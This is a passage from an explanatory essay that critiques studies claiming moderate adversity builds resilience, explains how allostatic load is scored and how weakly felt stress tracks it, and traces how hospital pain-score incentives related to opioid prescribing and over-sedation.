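| Life satisfaction | −0.06 | 0.34 | −0.33 | 0.29 |

People with two to four past adverse events tended to report the best outcomes. On a seven-point scale, their life satisfaction was about 0.4 of a point higher than that of people with no adversity, which is noticeable but not large. For global distress, the gap was half that size or less. The difference was much larger for people with high adversity, whose distress was about half a standard deviation above the lowest point on the fitted curve.

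The team also examined who coped best with new adversity. About 1,500 people had reported any adverse events they had experienced in a recent six-month period and also answered later surveys. Among those with no earlier adversity, recent events were associated with a clear rise in distress. The rise was smaller among people with high earlier adversity and almost absent among those with an intermediate amount. This tests toughness more directly, but it depends on very few people. At least half the panel had no recent event, so those with a recent event and no earlier ones probably numbered a few dozen.

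In 2013, Seery and four colleagues reported laboratory studies of the same question in *An upside to adversity?* In one, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, and people with a moderate number of past adverse events reacted less badly to the pain than people with none or with many. In another, volunteers took a test while the researchers recorded their heart and blood vessel responses. Those with a moderate number of adverse events showed more of the pattern that psychologists link to feeling equal to a task. Everyone in each study faced the same stressor, whereas in the panel one person's recent event might have been far worse than another's. But the researchers did not control the volunteers' pasts, so people with no adversity might still have differed from the others in some way unrelated to toughness.

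### Who reaches 44 without any adversity?

The 194 people who reported no adversity matter most to the argument, which is that they did worse than expected. Their average age was 44. A 44-year-old who reports never having lost anyone close, been seriously ill or had serious money trouble has either been very lucky or not reported everything.

Unhappy people may remember more bad events, which would make adversity look more harmful than it is. Seery and colleagues reply that this would produce a straight line, not worse outcomes among people who remembered no adversity. That is a good reply, but it doesn't address carelessness. Someone hurrying through a web survey might answer "no" to all 37 questions about adversity and then answer the rest roughly at random. Most people score near the bottom of a distress scale, so random answers would make a careless person look more distressed than average.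 The people who reported no adversity did rate themselves as less conscientious than those with two to four events, which is consistent with this explanation, although only 115 of the 194 answered the personality questions. Even a few dozen careless people could noticeably shift the average of a group of 194.

The people with no adversity were also poorer than those with two to four events, with typical household incomes of $30,000 to $35,000 against $40,000 to $45,000, and fewer of them were white. The curves remained after the team adjusted for income, ethnicity, age, health and several other characteristics, and after a separate adjustment for personality. The team found no sign that people with no adversity were more isolated than people with a few events, judging by whether they had ever married and whether they lived alone. They were also no less likely to have a job, and the team used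 employment as a rough sign of whether someone seeks out opportunities that might go wrong.

Marriage and living arrangements are crude measures of a social life, however, and the count of adverse events partly reflects how many people someone has to lose. Bereavements made up 40 per cent of the events, and illnesses or injuries of loved ones another 15 per cent. A woman with six close friends is more likely to have lost one than a woman with a single friend, and she may be more satisfied with her life because of the other five. Adversity would then be associated with higher life satisfaction without having caused it.

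Survivorship bias probably makes high adversity look less harmful than it is. The panel could include only people who were alive, had a telephone and were willing to answer questions, so it missed people whom adversity had killed or had left homeless or in prison. Their absence is unlikely to explain why people with a few events did better than people with none, because few people disappear from surveys after two or three ordinary misfortunes. Dropout during the study probably doesn't explain it either. About 83 per cent of the panel answered later surveys. People with less adversity were somewhat more likely to leave, but the team found no sign that, at any level of past adversity, those who left had been doing better or worse at the start than those who stayed.

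### Why a bend is not always a U

A significant squared term shows that a line bends, but not that it ever changes direction, because harm that grows at an increasing rate would also produce a bend. Seery and colleagues knew this, so they also tested the slope at zero adversity. But that slope comes from the same fitted parabola, which can only bend in one way.

Fitting a parabola can make adversity look beneficial when it is not. Suppose people with zero, one or two adverse events all have a distress score of 0, people with three score 1, and people with four score 2. The first two events do no harm, but nobody benefits from adversity. With equal numbers of people at each count, the best-fitting parabola starts at 0.03, falls to −0.11 at one event, and climbs to 2.03 at four. It slopes downward at zero only because it has to bend sharply enough to match the rise at the other end. In a large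 enough sample, that downward slope would be statistically significant, and researchers could report it as a benefit.

In 2018 the psychologist Uri Simonsohn showed that this mistake can be very common, and that in some situations a quadratic regression will wrongly find a U every time. He proposed instead fitting two straight lines, one for low values and one for high values, with a procedure for choosing the dividing point. The test finds a U only if both slopes are significant and have opposite signs. In the made-up example, the line for low values would be flat or would rise, so the test would find no U.

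Seery and colleagues could not have used this test, which was published eight years after their paper. They did plot the raw average at each number of events, and those averages also look best at around two to four events. This evidence does not depend on fitting a parabola. They also compressed the most extreme scores before fitting the curves. When they repeated the analysis without compressing them, the slope at zero remained significant for three outcomes but not for global distress (p = 0.16). The benefit is therefore least certain for global distress, the outcome most like an everyday distress score.

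### Studies that found no benefit, or a complicated one

*Lifetime Adversity in the Context of Monthly Adversity and Psychological Well-Being* (2022) reports on 358 Americans aged 50 to 65 who were surveyed every month for two years. In months when something bad happened, people with more lifetime adversity had larger increases in depression, anxiety and negative affect, and larger drops in positive affect. The researchers call this cumulative disadvantage. They also looked for the opposite pattern, "steeling," in which past adversity toughens people against new adversity, but found only limited evidence of it, and only for life satisfaction. The sample is much smaller than the national panel and covers a narrow range of ages, but monthly surveys ask about events while they are fresh, and two years of them show how each person's mood changes when something bad happens.

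Hirch (2026), in *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course*, analyzed 2006 and 2007 interviews with 5,064 people in England, nearly all aged 50 or over, and counted how many of 22 kinds of adverse event each had experienced. Each additional kind was associated with 30 per cent higher odds of having at least four of eight depressive symptoms, 0.75 points less life satisfaction on a 30-point scale, and 0.91 points less quality of life on a 57-point scale. Events that happened to the person, such as an assault or a divorce, were associated with worse outcomes than events that mainly affected someone else.

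Hirch tested for a curve with the usual squared term and with a smoothing spline, a flexible line that follows the data without being forced into a parabola. The squared term was not significant for any outcome. The spline stayed close to straight except at the very top, where there were ten or fewer people.

This is good evidence against a large benefit, but weaker evidence against a small one. The dispute is about the low end of the curve, and few people over 50 can have had none of the 22 kinds of event (nearly two-thirds had seen a close friend or relative die or come close to death). Hirch also had to leave out almost half of the original participants because of missing information, and had no record of what people were like before the events happened.

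Hormesis might be easier to find in childhood, if young people adapt more easily. In *Strengthening through adversity*, Oshri, Howard and colleagues (2024) tested for it in 11,878 American children, followed from about age 10 to about 13. They separated three kinds of adversity: family conflict, deprivation (mainly poverty and related hardships) and unpredictable home life. Children with low to moderate family conflict later had fewer internalizing problems, such as anxiety and sadness, than children with almost none. Moderate deprivation was associated with fewer externalizing problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking. Unpredictability at every level was associated with more problems, which fits the findings on macaques whose mothers' food supply kept switching between easy and hard to get.

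The two curves are less convincing than they first appear. They mostly did not show up with a squared term, and emerged only when the team added a cubed term, which allows a line to bend twice. The curve for family conflict falls, rises, and then falls again among children with the most conflict. Taken literally, this means that severe family conflict becomes less harmful as it gets worse. The equation was more likely fitting a bump in the data than capturing a real strengthening of the worst-off children. Each benefit also appeared at two years but not at three, and the full models, which included factors such as age and sex, explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the change in children's problems.

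Oshri and other colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2022 among young adults, but they measured how stressed people felt instead of what hardships they had lived through. Ratings of stress are closer to a distress score, but they make cause and effect harder to separate, because some people may feel only moderately stressed as a result of coping well.

### Twenty-three studies together

Single studies have produced conflicting results, so the best guide is a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies. Chen, Ma and Gan (2026), in *The curvilinear relationship between stress and mental health*, searched English and Chinese databases for studies that had tested a squared term. They found 23 studies with 31,422 participants, 59 straight-line effects and 59 squared ones. Neither of Seery's studies is among the 23, so the pooled result is a separate check on them.

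The correlation between stress and mental health was −0.173, meaning that people with more stress tended to have worse mental health. The pooled semi-partial correlation for the squared term, which measures what a curve adds beyond a straight line, was −0.053. The minus sign means that the curve bends downward, like an upside-down U.

Squaring each figure gives the share of the differences between people's mental health that it accounts for:

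(−0.173)² ≈ 0.030, or about 3 per cent

(−0.053)² ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent

The straight line therefore explains roughly ten times as much of the differences as the bend does, and together they leave about 97 per cent unexplained. A 3 per cent share can still matter a great deal across a whole population. But knowing the amount of stress in a particular person's life helps only a little in predicting how that person is doing, and knowing that the line is curved adds almost nothing.

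Chen and colleagues conclude that the straight-line relationship dominates, and they treat the bend as preliminary support for the idea that moderate stress may help. Even that may be generous, because of where the curve would have to turn. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a person's stress is above average. If stress scores follow a bell curve, the two pooled figures correspond roughly to

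mental health = −0.173z − 0.037z²

which peaks at about z = −2.3. Only about one person in a hundred has so little stress. For the other 99, less stress goes with better mental health, and the bend means mainly that each additional amount of stress does more harm than the one before. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real stress scores are often lopsided and some of the 23 studies may have found a clear peak much closer to the average. Still, the pooled numbers do not require any benefit for most people.

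The effect of adversity probably varies more than one average suggests, because results differed a lot from study to study and the studies measured very different things, including time pressure at work, discrimination, combat and community violence. There is little reason to expect the same curve for time pressure and combat. The straight-line harm was clear in healthy populations but not significant among people who had been through trauma, and it was clear for outcomes like depression but not for positive ones like well-being. Chen and colleagues caution that limited statistical power makes the curve harder to judge.

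The team could include only studies that reported a squared term, which may have made the bend look bigger than it is. Researchers who try a squared term and find nothing often leave it out or mention it in a supplement, as Hirch did. The team ran standard checks for publication bias, but these can miss unreported results. The evidence suggests that more adversity usually goes with worse mental health, and that a little may be slightly better than none for some people and some kinds of adversity.

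### What past adversity implies about present distress

Even if the 2010 curve is correct and entirely causal, it doesn't justify adding hardship to anyone's life. Of the 2,398 people in the panel, 69 per cent had already experienced five or more adverse events, and only 12 per cent had experienced fewer than two. One more event for everyone would therefore move far more people away from the best range than towards it. People who have had no adversity will probably experience some before long anyway.

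The later scores also leave out the event itself. A father whose child dies may find, ten years on, that smaller losses upset him less. But the death and the years of grief also count towards his welfare, and a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation on a questionnaire doesn't come close to making up for them. For the same reason, the prospect of making people tougher doesn't justify tolerating preventable hardship, such as a landlord leaving a building dangerous.

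These surveys provide very little evidence about relieving distress that someone already feels, because they counted events and not what happened afterward. A widow whose friends sat with her every evening and a widow who had nobody each count as one bereavement. None of the studies compared people whose distress someone relieved with people who got no such relief, so any benefit of a few past events may have gone mostly to people who received comfort. Dienstbier's theory, in which recovery helps build toughness, gives a reason to expect this.

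The findings are slightly stronger evidence against avoiding situations, because a person kept away from every difficulty gets no practice at coping. But the 37 kinds of event were things like deaths, assaults and disasters, which any sensible helper would prevent. Helpers more often face a real choice about smaller situations, such as a party, a driving lesson or a hard conversation with a boss. Researchers can test directly whether avoiding those harms someone, by assigning some people to face what they fear.

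## People who report little distress while their bodies carry the strain

The surveys of lifetime adversity relied on people's own accounts, so they could not detect damage that people don't feel. In rural Georgia, in the United States, a team including the psychologists Gene Brody, Edith Chen and Gregory Miller followed several hundred Black children from age 11 to 31, taking physical measurements as well as asking questions. Children from poor families whose teachers rated them highly later reported little depression, but at 19 their bodies showed more strain than those of equally poor children with lower ratings.

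### Hard-working children in poor families

Brody, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Resilience Only Skin Deep?*, studied 489 young people from nine counties with some of the highest poverty rates in the country. When the children were 11, 12 and 13, the team counted how many of six disadvantages each family had: an income below the poverty line, a main caregiver who had not finished high school, a caregiver without a job, a single parent, welfare payments, and too little money for the family's needs in the caregiver's view. Families had an average of 2.3. Each year a teacher also rated the child's competence and self-control, for example how often the child stuck with long, unpleasant tasks until they were finished.

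At 19, the participants answered questions about 20 symptoms of depression, and about aggression, rule-breaking, smoking, drinking and drugs. Researchers visited them at home, measured their resting blood pressure, height and weight, and collected all the urine they passed from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. A laboratory measured the stress hormones cortisol, epinephrine (adrenaline) and norepinephrine in the urine. Allostatic load was scored from six markers, which were the three hormones, upper and lower blood pressure, and body mass index. Each person got one point for every marker on which they were in the top quarter of the sample, so scores ran from 0 to 6.

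Among children from families with many disadvantages, the published slopes imply that those whose teacher ratings were one standard deviation above average would score about 4.7 points lower on a 60-point depression scale at 19 than those rated one standard deviation below. Their allostatic load would be about 0.4 points higher. Highly rated children from the most disadvantaged families reported the fewest symptoms of any group and had the highest load. Among children from families with few disadvantages, those with high ratings had slightly lower load, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

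Across the whole sample, load was almost uncorrelated with depressive symptoms (−0.04) and with the 19-year-olds' ratings of their own general health (0.04). A nurse who asked them how they felt, physically or mentally, would have learned almost nothing about their load.

The effect is small, however. The combination of disadvantage and competence accounted for 1.5 per cent of the differences in load, and the team's full model accounted for 4.3 per cent, so a good school report is a poor guide to any one child's physical health. High load at 19 is also not an illness. And a depression questionnaire is only one kind of distress measure. A student with two jobs and a full set of classes might be cheerful and hopeful but exhausted, and asking how stretched she felt might have identified the strain.

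### How researchers add up allostatic load

Most researchers build an allostatic load index by choosing some markers, setting a cut-off for each, and counting how many of a person's values fall on the wrong side. Christensen, Dich and colleagues (2019), in *Objective and subjective stress, personality, and allostatic load*, used 14 markers in 5,512 Danes aged 49 to 63. They set each cut-off at the edge of the worst quarter of the sample, separately for men and women. The table shows how an invented man of 55 would score under their rules.

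| Marker | Cut-off for men | His value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | above 2.40 mg/l | 1.2 | 0 |
| Interleukin-6 (inflammation) | above 3.04 pg/ml | 2.1 | 0 |
| TNF alpha (inflammation) | above 5.76 pg/ml | 5.0 | 0 |
| Diastolic (lower) blood pressure | above 96 mmHg | 97 | 1 |
| Systolic (upper) blood pressure | above 149 mmHg | 151 | 1 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) | above 5.68% | 5.5 | 0 |
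| Total cholesterol | above 6.90 mmol/l | 6.2 | 0 |
| HDL ("good") cholesterol | below 1.14 mmol/l | 1.10 | 1 |
| LDL ("bad") cholesterol | above 3.59 mmol/l | 3.1 | 0 |
| Triglycerides (another blood fat) | above 2.33 mmol/l | 2.5 | 1 |
| Body mass index | above 28.5 | 29 | 1 |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Body fat | above 24.9% | 24 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | above 6.10 mmol/l | 5.8 | 0 |
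| **Allostatic load** | | | **6** |

The man's score of 6 is about one standard deviation above the average of 3.4 for men in the sample. It comes from only three problems (blood pressure, blood fats and weight), each counted twice.

Under this scoring, a man gets a point for a diastolic pressure of 97 but not for 96, and he gets no more for 120, which is dangerously high. A man with a blood pressure of 145 over 94 gets no points for it, although many doctors would diagnose hypertension, because so many of the middle-aged men in the sample had similar readings. Since about a quarter of people fall in the worst quarter on each marker, the average score over 14 markers has to be close to 3.5, however healthy or sick the population is. The average on the six Georgia markers was 1.5 for the same reason. This kind of index can compare people within a sample, but it can't show whether a whole population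 is under strain.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. Half the Georgia markers were stress hormones, but the Danish index included none. Morley, Mount and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived stress and allostatic load*, used 12 components, including an asthma diagnosis. They gave anyone on blood pressure medication a point for systolic pressure, whatever the reading. The score of the man in the table could therefore differ between studies even if his body had not changed.

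*Towards a consensus definition of allostatic load* describes more than 30 years of research without a consistent definition, and looks for one by analyzing 40 markers in 67,126 people from 13 cohorts. A list of five markers predicted death at least as well as more elaborate lists. The five were C-reactive protein, resting heart rate, HDL cholesterol, waist-to-height ratio and HbA1c, none of which is a stress hormone.

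### How strain can build up in someone who feels fine

None of McEwen's four patterns of wear requires the person to feel bad. A student who braces herself several times a day among classmates who make her feel unwelcome may still be in good spirits every evening, while the effects of those repeated stress responses add up. Someone may stop noticing a stressor even though their body never gets used to it. A response that fails to shut off can continue through sleep, when the person can't report distress. Collecting urine overnight, as the Georgia team did, is one way to detect this.

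A stress response that is too weak is harder to detect, even with laboratory tests. Researchers who give a point only for high cortisol will count someone who makes too little of it as healthy on that marker. A weak response can lead to inflammation, which the Georgia index didn't measure. The Danish index included three markers of inflammation but not cortisol. Researchers also can't distinguish the four patterns from one home visit, so a doctor can't tell from a high score whether the patient needs fewer demands, more sleep or medical treatment.

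To explain why striving in particular might wear down the body, Brody and colleagues draw on John Henryism, the epidemiologist Sherman James's term for coping by sheer effort and determination, however heavy the obstacles. James named it after a legendary Black railroad worker who beat a steam drill in a contest and then died of exhaustion. James found that poor adults who coped this way had higher blood pressure than poor adults who didn't. The shock experiments suggest a reason. Control protected the animals, and a teenager who works hard to cope still has little of it, because her work doesn't end her family's poverty, at least not for many years.

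Another explanation is that people under strain comfort themselves in ways that harm them later. *Framing resilience linked to parental ethnic-racial socialization as hidden* describes a model in which segregation has left many Black neighborhoods with plenty of fast-food chains and liquor stores and fewer places that promote health. Eating for comfort after a bad day would lower a person's distress score that evening and raise their body mass index over the years. The same habit would then cause both the low distress and the high physical load. Among the Georgia strivers, the comfort would have to come mostly from food, since they reported less smoking, drinking and drug use than their peers.

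### The same people at 27 and 31, and other people

Brody, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence of Skin-Deep Resilience in African American Adults*, re-examined 368 of the participants at age 27. They counted how many of the five components of metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that often comes before diabetes and heart disease, each person had: a large waist, high blood pressure, high triglycerides, high blood sugar and low HDL cholesterol. Among people who had shown high self-control as children, those who had been poor at all six checks between ages 11 and 18 had about 0.7 more components than those who had never been poor. Among people with low self-control, years in poverty made no clear difference. High self-control in childhood was still linked to more college degrees and fewer depressive symptoms, whatever the family's income.

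The pattern did not appear for a full diagnosis of metabolic syndrome. The team had predicted this, reasoning that few people so young have the syndrome, although 76 of the 368 participants already did. The team also tested whether stress hormones at age 19 explained the later health problems, but they did not. The team suggests that eight years may be too long a gap for such a test, but the result leaves the proposed mechanism without direct support.

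In *Family Disadvantage, Education, and Health Outcomes Among Black Youths*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) diagnosed metabolic syndrome in 125 of 329 participants by age 31. College graduates had slightly fewer mental health problems than participants who had not finished college. Among participants whose families had struggled most to pay for basic needs, graduates had about four times the odds of metabolic syndrome that non-graduates had, but among those whose families had struggled least, they had about a sixth of the odds.

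The fourfold figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.003 to 15.5. Only 66 of the 329 participants had degrees. If hardship followed a bell curve, about 22 participants would have had at least as much hardship as the comparison assumes, and perhaps four of them would have been graduates, so the estimate depends heavily on a line fitted to everyone else. The team also changed its measures of striving, hardship and bodily strain from one age to the next. Each choice is defensible, but three positive results from one group, with different measures each time, are much weaker evidence than positive results from three separate studies.

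Other samples provide some independent support. Lauren Gaydosh and colleagues reported in 2018 that Black and Hispanic Americans from poor backgrounds who completed college had fewer depressive symptoms but were more likely to have metabolic syndrome. White Americans did not show this pattern. Brody and colleagues list further studies of Black Americans that found the same pattern for cell aging, diabetes risk and respiratory infection after deliberate exposure to a virus.

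The closest thing to an experiment comes from France, which raised the number of years of compulsory schooling. Chen, Yu and colleagues recount that, among people from poor families, those born late enough for the new rule had higher blood pressure as adults than those born earlier. Date of birth decided who got the extra schooling, so differences in character can't easily explain the result. But the comparison tests the effect of more school, not of trying harder, and people born in different years differ in other ways too.

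Other results are less clear. *Associations between adolescent adversity and young adult depression symptoms and allostatic load* tested the idea in young adults of Mexican origin. Those with fewer depressive symptoms than their past hardship would predict tended to have higher allostatic load, but the link was not statistically significant for either economic hardship (p = 0.09) or discrimination (p = 0.06). The link for discrimination became significant only when the researchers included people with fewer recorded biomarkers.

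*Allostatic load is not associated with augmented vasoconstrictive response* reports that in young Black adults, neither perceived stress nor John Henryism was significantly related to allostatic load, while everyday discrimination was. Its p-values imply a sample of about 27 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of either. The link with discrimination is at least consistent with Gaydosh's finding that a degree did not come with the same physical strain for White Americans from poor families.

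### How little felt stress reveals about the body

Larger samples make it easier to measure how closely reported stress matches physical strain. Christensen and colleagues asked their Danish participants how often in the past four weeks they had felt stressed, tense or irritable, or had trouble relaxing. The answers had a correlation of 0.06 with allostatic load and accounted for less than half of 1 per cent of the differences in load between people. The number of major life events since the age of 20 had a correlation of 0.07 with load. Years of education predicted load much more strongly than either.

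Part of the mismatch comes from timing, because four weeks of irritation are a poor guide to decades of wear on the body. The Danish index also leaves out hormones, which respond more quickly to how someone feels now, and this may add to the mismatch.

Morley and colleagues studied 7,415 American adults under 65, of whom 1,877 had high load, defined as a score of at least 6 out of 12. Of those 1,877, 725 reported low stress and 218 reported high stress. If stress and load had been unrelated, about 813 of the high-load group would have reported low stress, so the questionnaire did only slightly better than chance. A clinic that offered check-ups only to people with high stress scores would have missed 1,659 of the 1,877.

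Age makes the mismatch look larger, because older people tend to report less stress and have more bodily wear. After adjusting for age and sex, people with high stress had 2.18 times the odds of high load compared with people with low stress. Also adjusting for income, education, loneliness, discrimination and other circumstances reduced the odds ratio to 1.28. The link seemed to be missing in the poorer half of the sample, where high load was more common. This difference between the richer and poorer halves could be chance (p = 0.12), but if it is real, a stress questionnaire is least able to identify high load among the people who most need help.

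### Load and early death

The strain can still be harmful. *Allostatic Load and Mortality* (2022), a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that people with high allostatic load died at a higher rate in every study. Across ten of the studies, the pooled hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.22 (confidence interval 1.14 to 1.30). If 100 in 10,000 people with low load die in a year, a ratio of 1.22 means about 122 in 10,000 with high load would die. For death from cardiovascular disease, the pooled ratio from six studies was 1.31. Results varied widely between studies, so the risk in a particular group may differ from these averages. Most participants were older adults, so the figures can't be applied directly to 19-year-olds in Georgia.

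A person's history of stressful events also predicts death. In *Do Stress Trajectories Predict Mortality in Older Men?* (2011), Aldwin, Molitor and colleagues tracked such events among Boston-area men for up to 18 years. After adjustment for education, smoking, drinking and similar factors, men with a moderate number of events died at 1.42 times the rate of men with few, and men with many died at 1.37 times that rate.

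Allostatic load predicts deaths, but it is harder to show that stress causes them. Poverty can raise blood pressure through stress, but also through bad food, pollution and poor medical care. Illness can also raise the markers used to measure load. Booker, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A systematic review and empiric examination of the conceptual and analytic overlap* that allostatic load is meant to measure wear on the body before disease appears, but may overlap with already having several diseases, particularly when researchers count medication. An index that adds a point for diabetes drugs is partly a count of diagnoses, and people with more diagnoses die sooner for reasons that need not involve stress.

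Doctors already check most of the Danish markers. High blood pressure and high blood sugar would predict early death even if stress had nothing to do with them. To justify the separate name, researchers need to show that the sum of the markers predicts illness better than the usual risk factors do in the same people, or that it responds to stress in a way those factors don't.

Some experimental evidence suggests that reducing strain at its source helps the body. In 2014, Miller, Brody and two colleagues reported on 272 families in rural Georgia, some of whom had been randomly assigned to a seven-week program on supportive parenting when the children were 11. Eight years later, the young people from families in the program had less inflammation than the others. The program improved how families treated each other, which is much closer to removing a cause of strain than to dulling a feeling.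 It didn't involve asking anyone to stop striving or toughen up.

### What a counsellor would miss

Suppose a school pays a counsellor more when students' depression scores are lower. A girl with top marks, a night job and four hours' sleep scores 5 out of 60, so the counsellor closes her file and sees a student who scored 30. That may be the right priority, since the other student is suffering now. But if the counsellor never asks about the girl's job or sleep, her score will give no reason to call her back.

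The bonus also gives the counsellor a reason to praise her for never complaining. Other students notice, and some start to answer the questionnaire the way she does, so their scores fall even though their lives are no easier. The Georgia studies can't show how often this happens, because they relied on participants' own reports of their moods, which don't distinguish people who felt fine from people who had learned to say they did.

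Paying the counsellor for lower allostatic load would not solve the problem. The man in the table could take tablets that bring his blood pressure down to 135 over 85, which would reduce his load on the Danish index from 6 to 4. He would still get a point for systolic pressure on the index that Morley and colleagues used, because he would be on medication. The tablets would be worth taking because they would lower his risk of a stroke, but he would still have the night shifts and debt that may have helped to raise his blood pressure.

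## Hospital pain scores and opioid treatment

From 2012, the United States government paid hospitals slightly more or less depending on what patients said about their pain. Many of those hospitals had already spent a decade recording each patient's pain as a number from 0 to 10, alongside temperature and blood pressure. They had good reason to, because doctors had left many patients in severe pain that drugs could relieve. But the drugs were often opioids, such as morphine and oxycodone, and too much of an opioid can stop a person breathing.

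### How pain became the fifth vital sign

Nurses traditionally check four vital signs: temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In the mid-1990s James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, proposed making pain the fifth. According to *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, a comparison of public and private health care, staff would ask about pain as regularly as they took the other measurements, accept the patient's answer and act on it. ACP Hospitalist (2014) quotes the original appeal: "Quality care means that pain is measured and treated."

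Hospitals did neglect patients' pain. David Baker, a doctor who became an executive at the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, recalled a patient he saw at a California teaching hospital in the early 1990s (American Hospital Association, 2016). The patient had cancer that had spread and was in severe pain, but was getting no pain medication because nobody had asked about the pain.

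At the end of the 1990s, the Veterans Health Administration began routinely screening patients in its hospitals with the 0-to-10 scale. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced standards requiring them to assess pain in every patient and respect a patient's right to pain management. *National summit tackles institutional' obstacles to pain management* had reported beforehand that the Commission would score hospitals on these standards. Hospitals take such scores seriously because most of them rely on accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the government insurance program for older people.

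Baker, in *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*, denies that the standards ever required drugs, a pain score of zero, or treating pain as a vital sign. The phrase "fifth vital sign" appeared only among examples of what some hospitals were doing, and the Joint Commission removed that example in 2002, according to the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons (2019). Critics read the documents differently. *The Opioid Epidemic*, in Physician's Weekly, quotes a 2001 Joint Commission monograph that described reassessing pain with every vital signs check as useful in some settings.

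Many doctors remembered the stronger version. As late as 2014, Herzig, Rothberg and colleagues wrote in *Opioid Utilization and Opioid-Related Adverse Events in Nonsurgical Patients in US Hospitals* that the Joint Commission "mandates assessing pain as a vital sign". Hospitals preparing for an inspection tend to do more than the rules require, and a number in every chart is easy to show an inspector.

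Recording a pain score did not always lead to treatment. Richard Mularski and colleagues (2006) compared patients' records from before and after a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles began recording pain as the fifth vital sign, and found no improvement in how doctors assessed or treated pain. About half of the patients who reported substantial pain got no new treatment for it at that visit.

### A survey with money attached

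In 2006 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched a national survey of hospital patients called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems, or HCAHPS. According to CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018), from 2007 most hospitals had to take part to get their full annual payment increase, from 2008 CMS published each hospital's results, and from October 2012 those results affected how much it paid the hospital.

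Patients who had needed medicine for pain answered two further questions about how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. The choices were never, sometimes, usually and always. Papp and Jerry point out in *Patient satisfaction surveys need to better address pain management* that only "always" earned the hospital credit.

The sum at stake was small. Tefera and Lehrman (2016), in *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse*, calculated it for CMS. Pain was one of eight equally weighted topics, the survey made up 25 per cent of a hospital's performance score, and that score affected 1.75 per cent of its basic Medicare payments:

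1/8 × 25% × 1.75% ≈ 0.055%

A hospital that received $100 million in basic payments therefore had about $55,000 riding on pain.

Some doctors thought pain scores affected hospital payment far more than they actually did. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, one doctor said that a hospital's payment depended on whether patients' pain was well controlled, and that this encouraged staff to control pain regardless of the dose. Managers could also match survey answers to individual doctors. Tefera and Lehrman warn that the survey is not valid for that purpose, but concede that CMS could only discourage the practice. In a survey of 1,100 Ohio doctors that Papp and Jerry describe, 74 per cent felt more pressure to prescribe opioids because of the incentives in patient surveys. Doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the result does not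 show whether those who felt pressure prescribed more opioids.

Prescribing more opioids may not have raised the scores. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores* reports a study of surgery in Michigan in which the 20% of hospitals that prescribed the least had an average pain score of 69.5, and the 20% that prescribed the most had 69.1. After an operation, though, patients take most of their prescribed opioids at home, and the survey asked about the hospital stay. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found that satisfaction scores did not change after a New York hospital system cut its opioid prescriptions for hip surgery, but only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the cut.

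By contrast, *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care* found that American adults with muscle and joint conditions were more likely to be highly satisfied with their care if they took opioids. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* describes the research on adults as mixed. These studies all examine whether opioid use is associated with higher satisfaction. Even if it isn't, doctors who believed it was could have prescribed more.

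In November 2016, CMS gave way and took pain out of the payment formula, while stating that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing (CMS 2016). In January 2018 it replaced the old questions with new ones about how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it (*HCAHPS Survey*). Some people feared that even these questions would encourage prescribing. Congress passed a law on the matter, and the agency dropped the new questions too in October 2019. A hospital where nobody asks about pain, like the one Baker remembered, no longer loses points for it on this survey.

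### Treating the number

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a single Florida cancer hospital that introduced a numerical pain treatment algorithm, a set of rules under which staff chose treatment according to the patient's own pain rating. Hector Vila and colleagues (2005) reported in *Anesthesia and Analgesia* that average satisfaction with pain control rose from 4.13 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after the change, while reported cases of over-sedation by opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days.

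Over-sedation is dangerous because opioids slow breathing as well as dulling pain, and a patient who is hard to wake may be close to breathing too little. In a hospital with 200 occupied beds, or 73,000 inpatient days a year, the two rates would mean about 8 cases a year before the change and 18 after it. Most of the ten extra patients would probably survive, because staff can reverse an overdose with the drug naloxone if they notice it in time. The quarter-point gain in satisfaction is equal to one patient in four raising their rating by a point, and across thousands of patients it may represent a lot of pain relieved. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that relief justified the added risk, but a manager who looked only at satisfaction would not have known that over-sedation had risen.

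Vila and colleagues found that in 94 per cent of the over-sedation cases, staff had recorded a drop in the patient's level of consciousness beforehand. Staff could have avoided much of the harm, while still asking for pain ratings, by checking how alert the patient was before giving the next dose.

A before-and-after study cannot show that the algorithm caused either change. The study did not include a similar hospital without an algorithm, and the mix of patients or the choice of drugs may have changed at the same time. A hospital that has just trained its staff in pain management may also report more bad reactions because they are looking for them. Satisfaction can rise just because someone keeps asking how the patient feels. The results are consistent with the algorithm leading to higher doses, but they come from one hospital.

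Herzig and colleagues provide some support from a much larger sample, 1.14 million admissions without surgery at 286 American hospitals in 2009 and 2010. Patients received opioids in 51 per cent of these admissions. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share still ranged from 33 per cent at one hospital to 64 per cent at another. Among patients who received opioids, those in the highest-prescribing quarter of hospitals were 23 per cent more likely to have a severe reaction than those in the lowest. Treating more people should not by itself raise the risk to each treated patient, so something else about these hospitals' care, perhaps the doses or the monitoring, seems to have been less safe, though their patients may also have been sicker in ways the records did not show.

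CMS sent the survey only to patients who left the hospital alive, so a patient who died there of an overdose never lowered the hospital's pain score.

### How pain relief can lead to more pain

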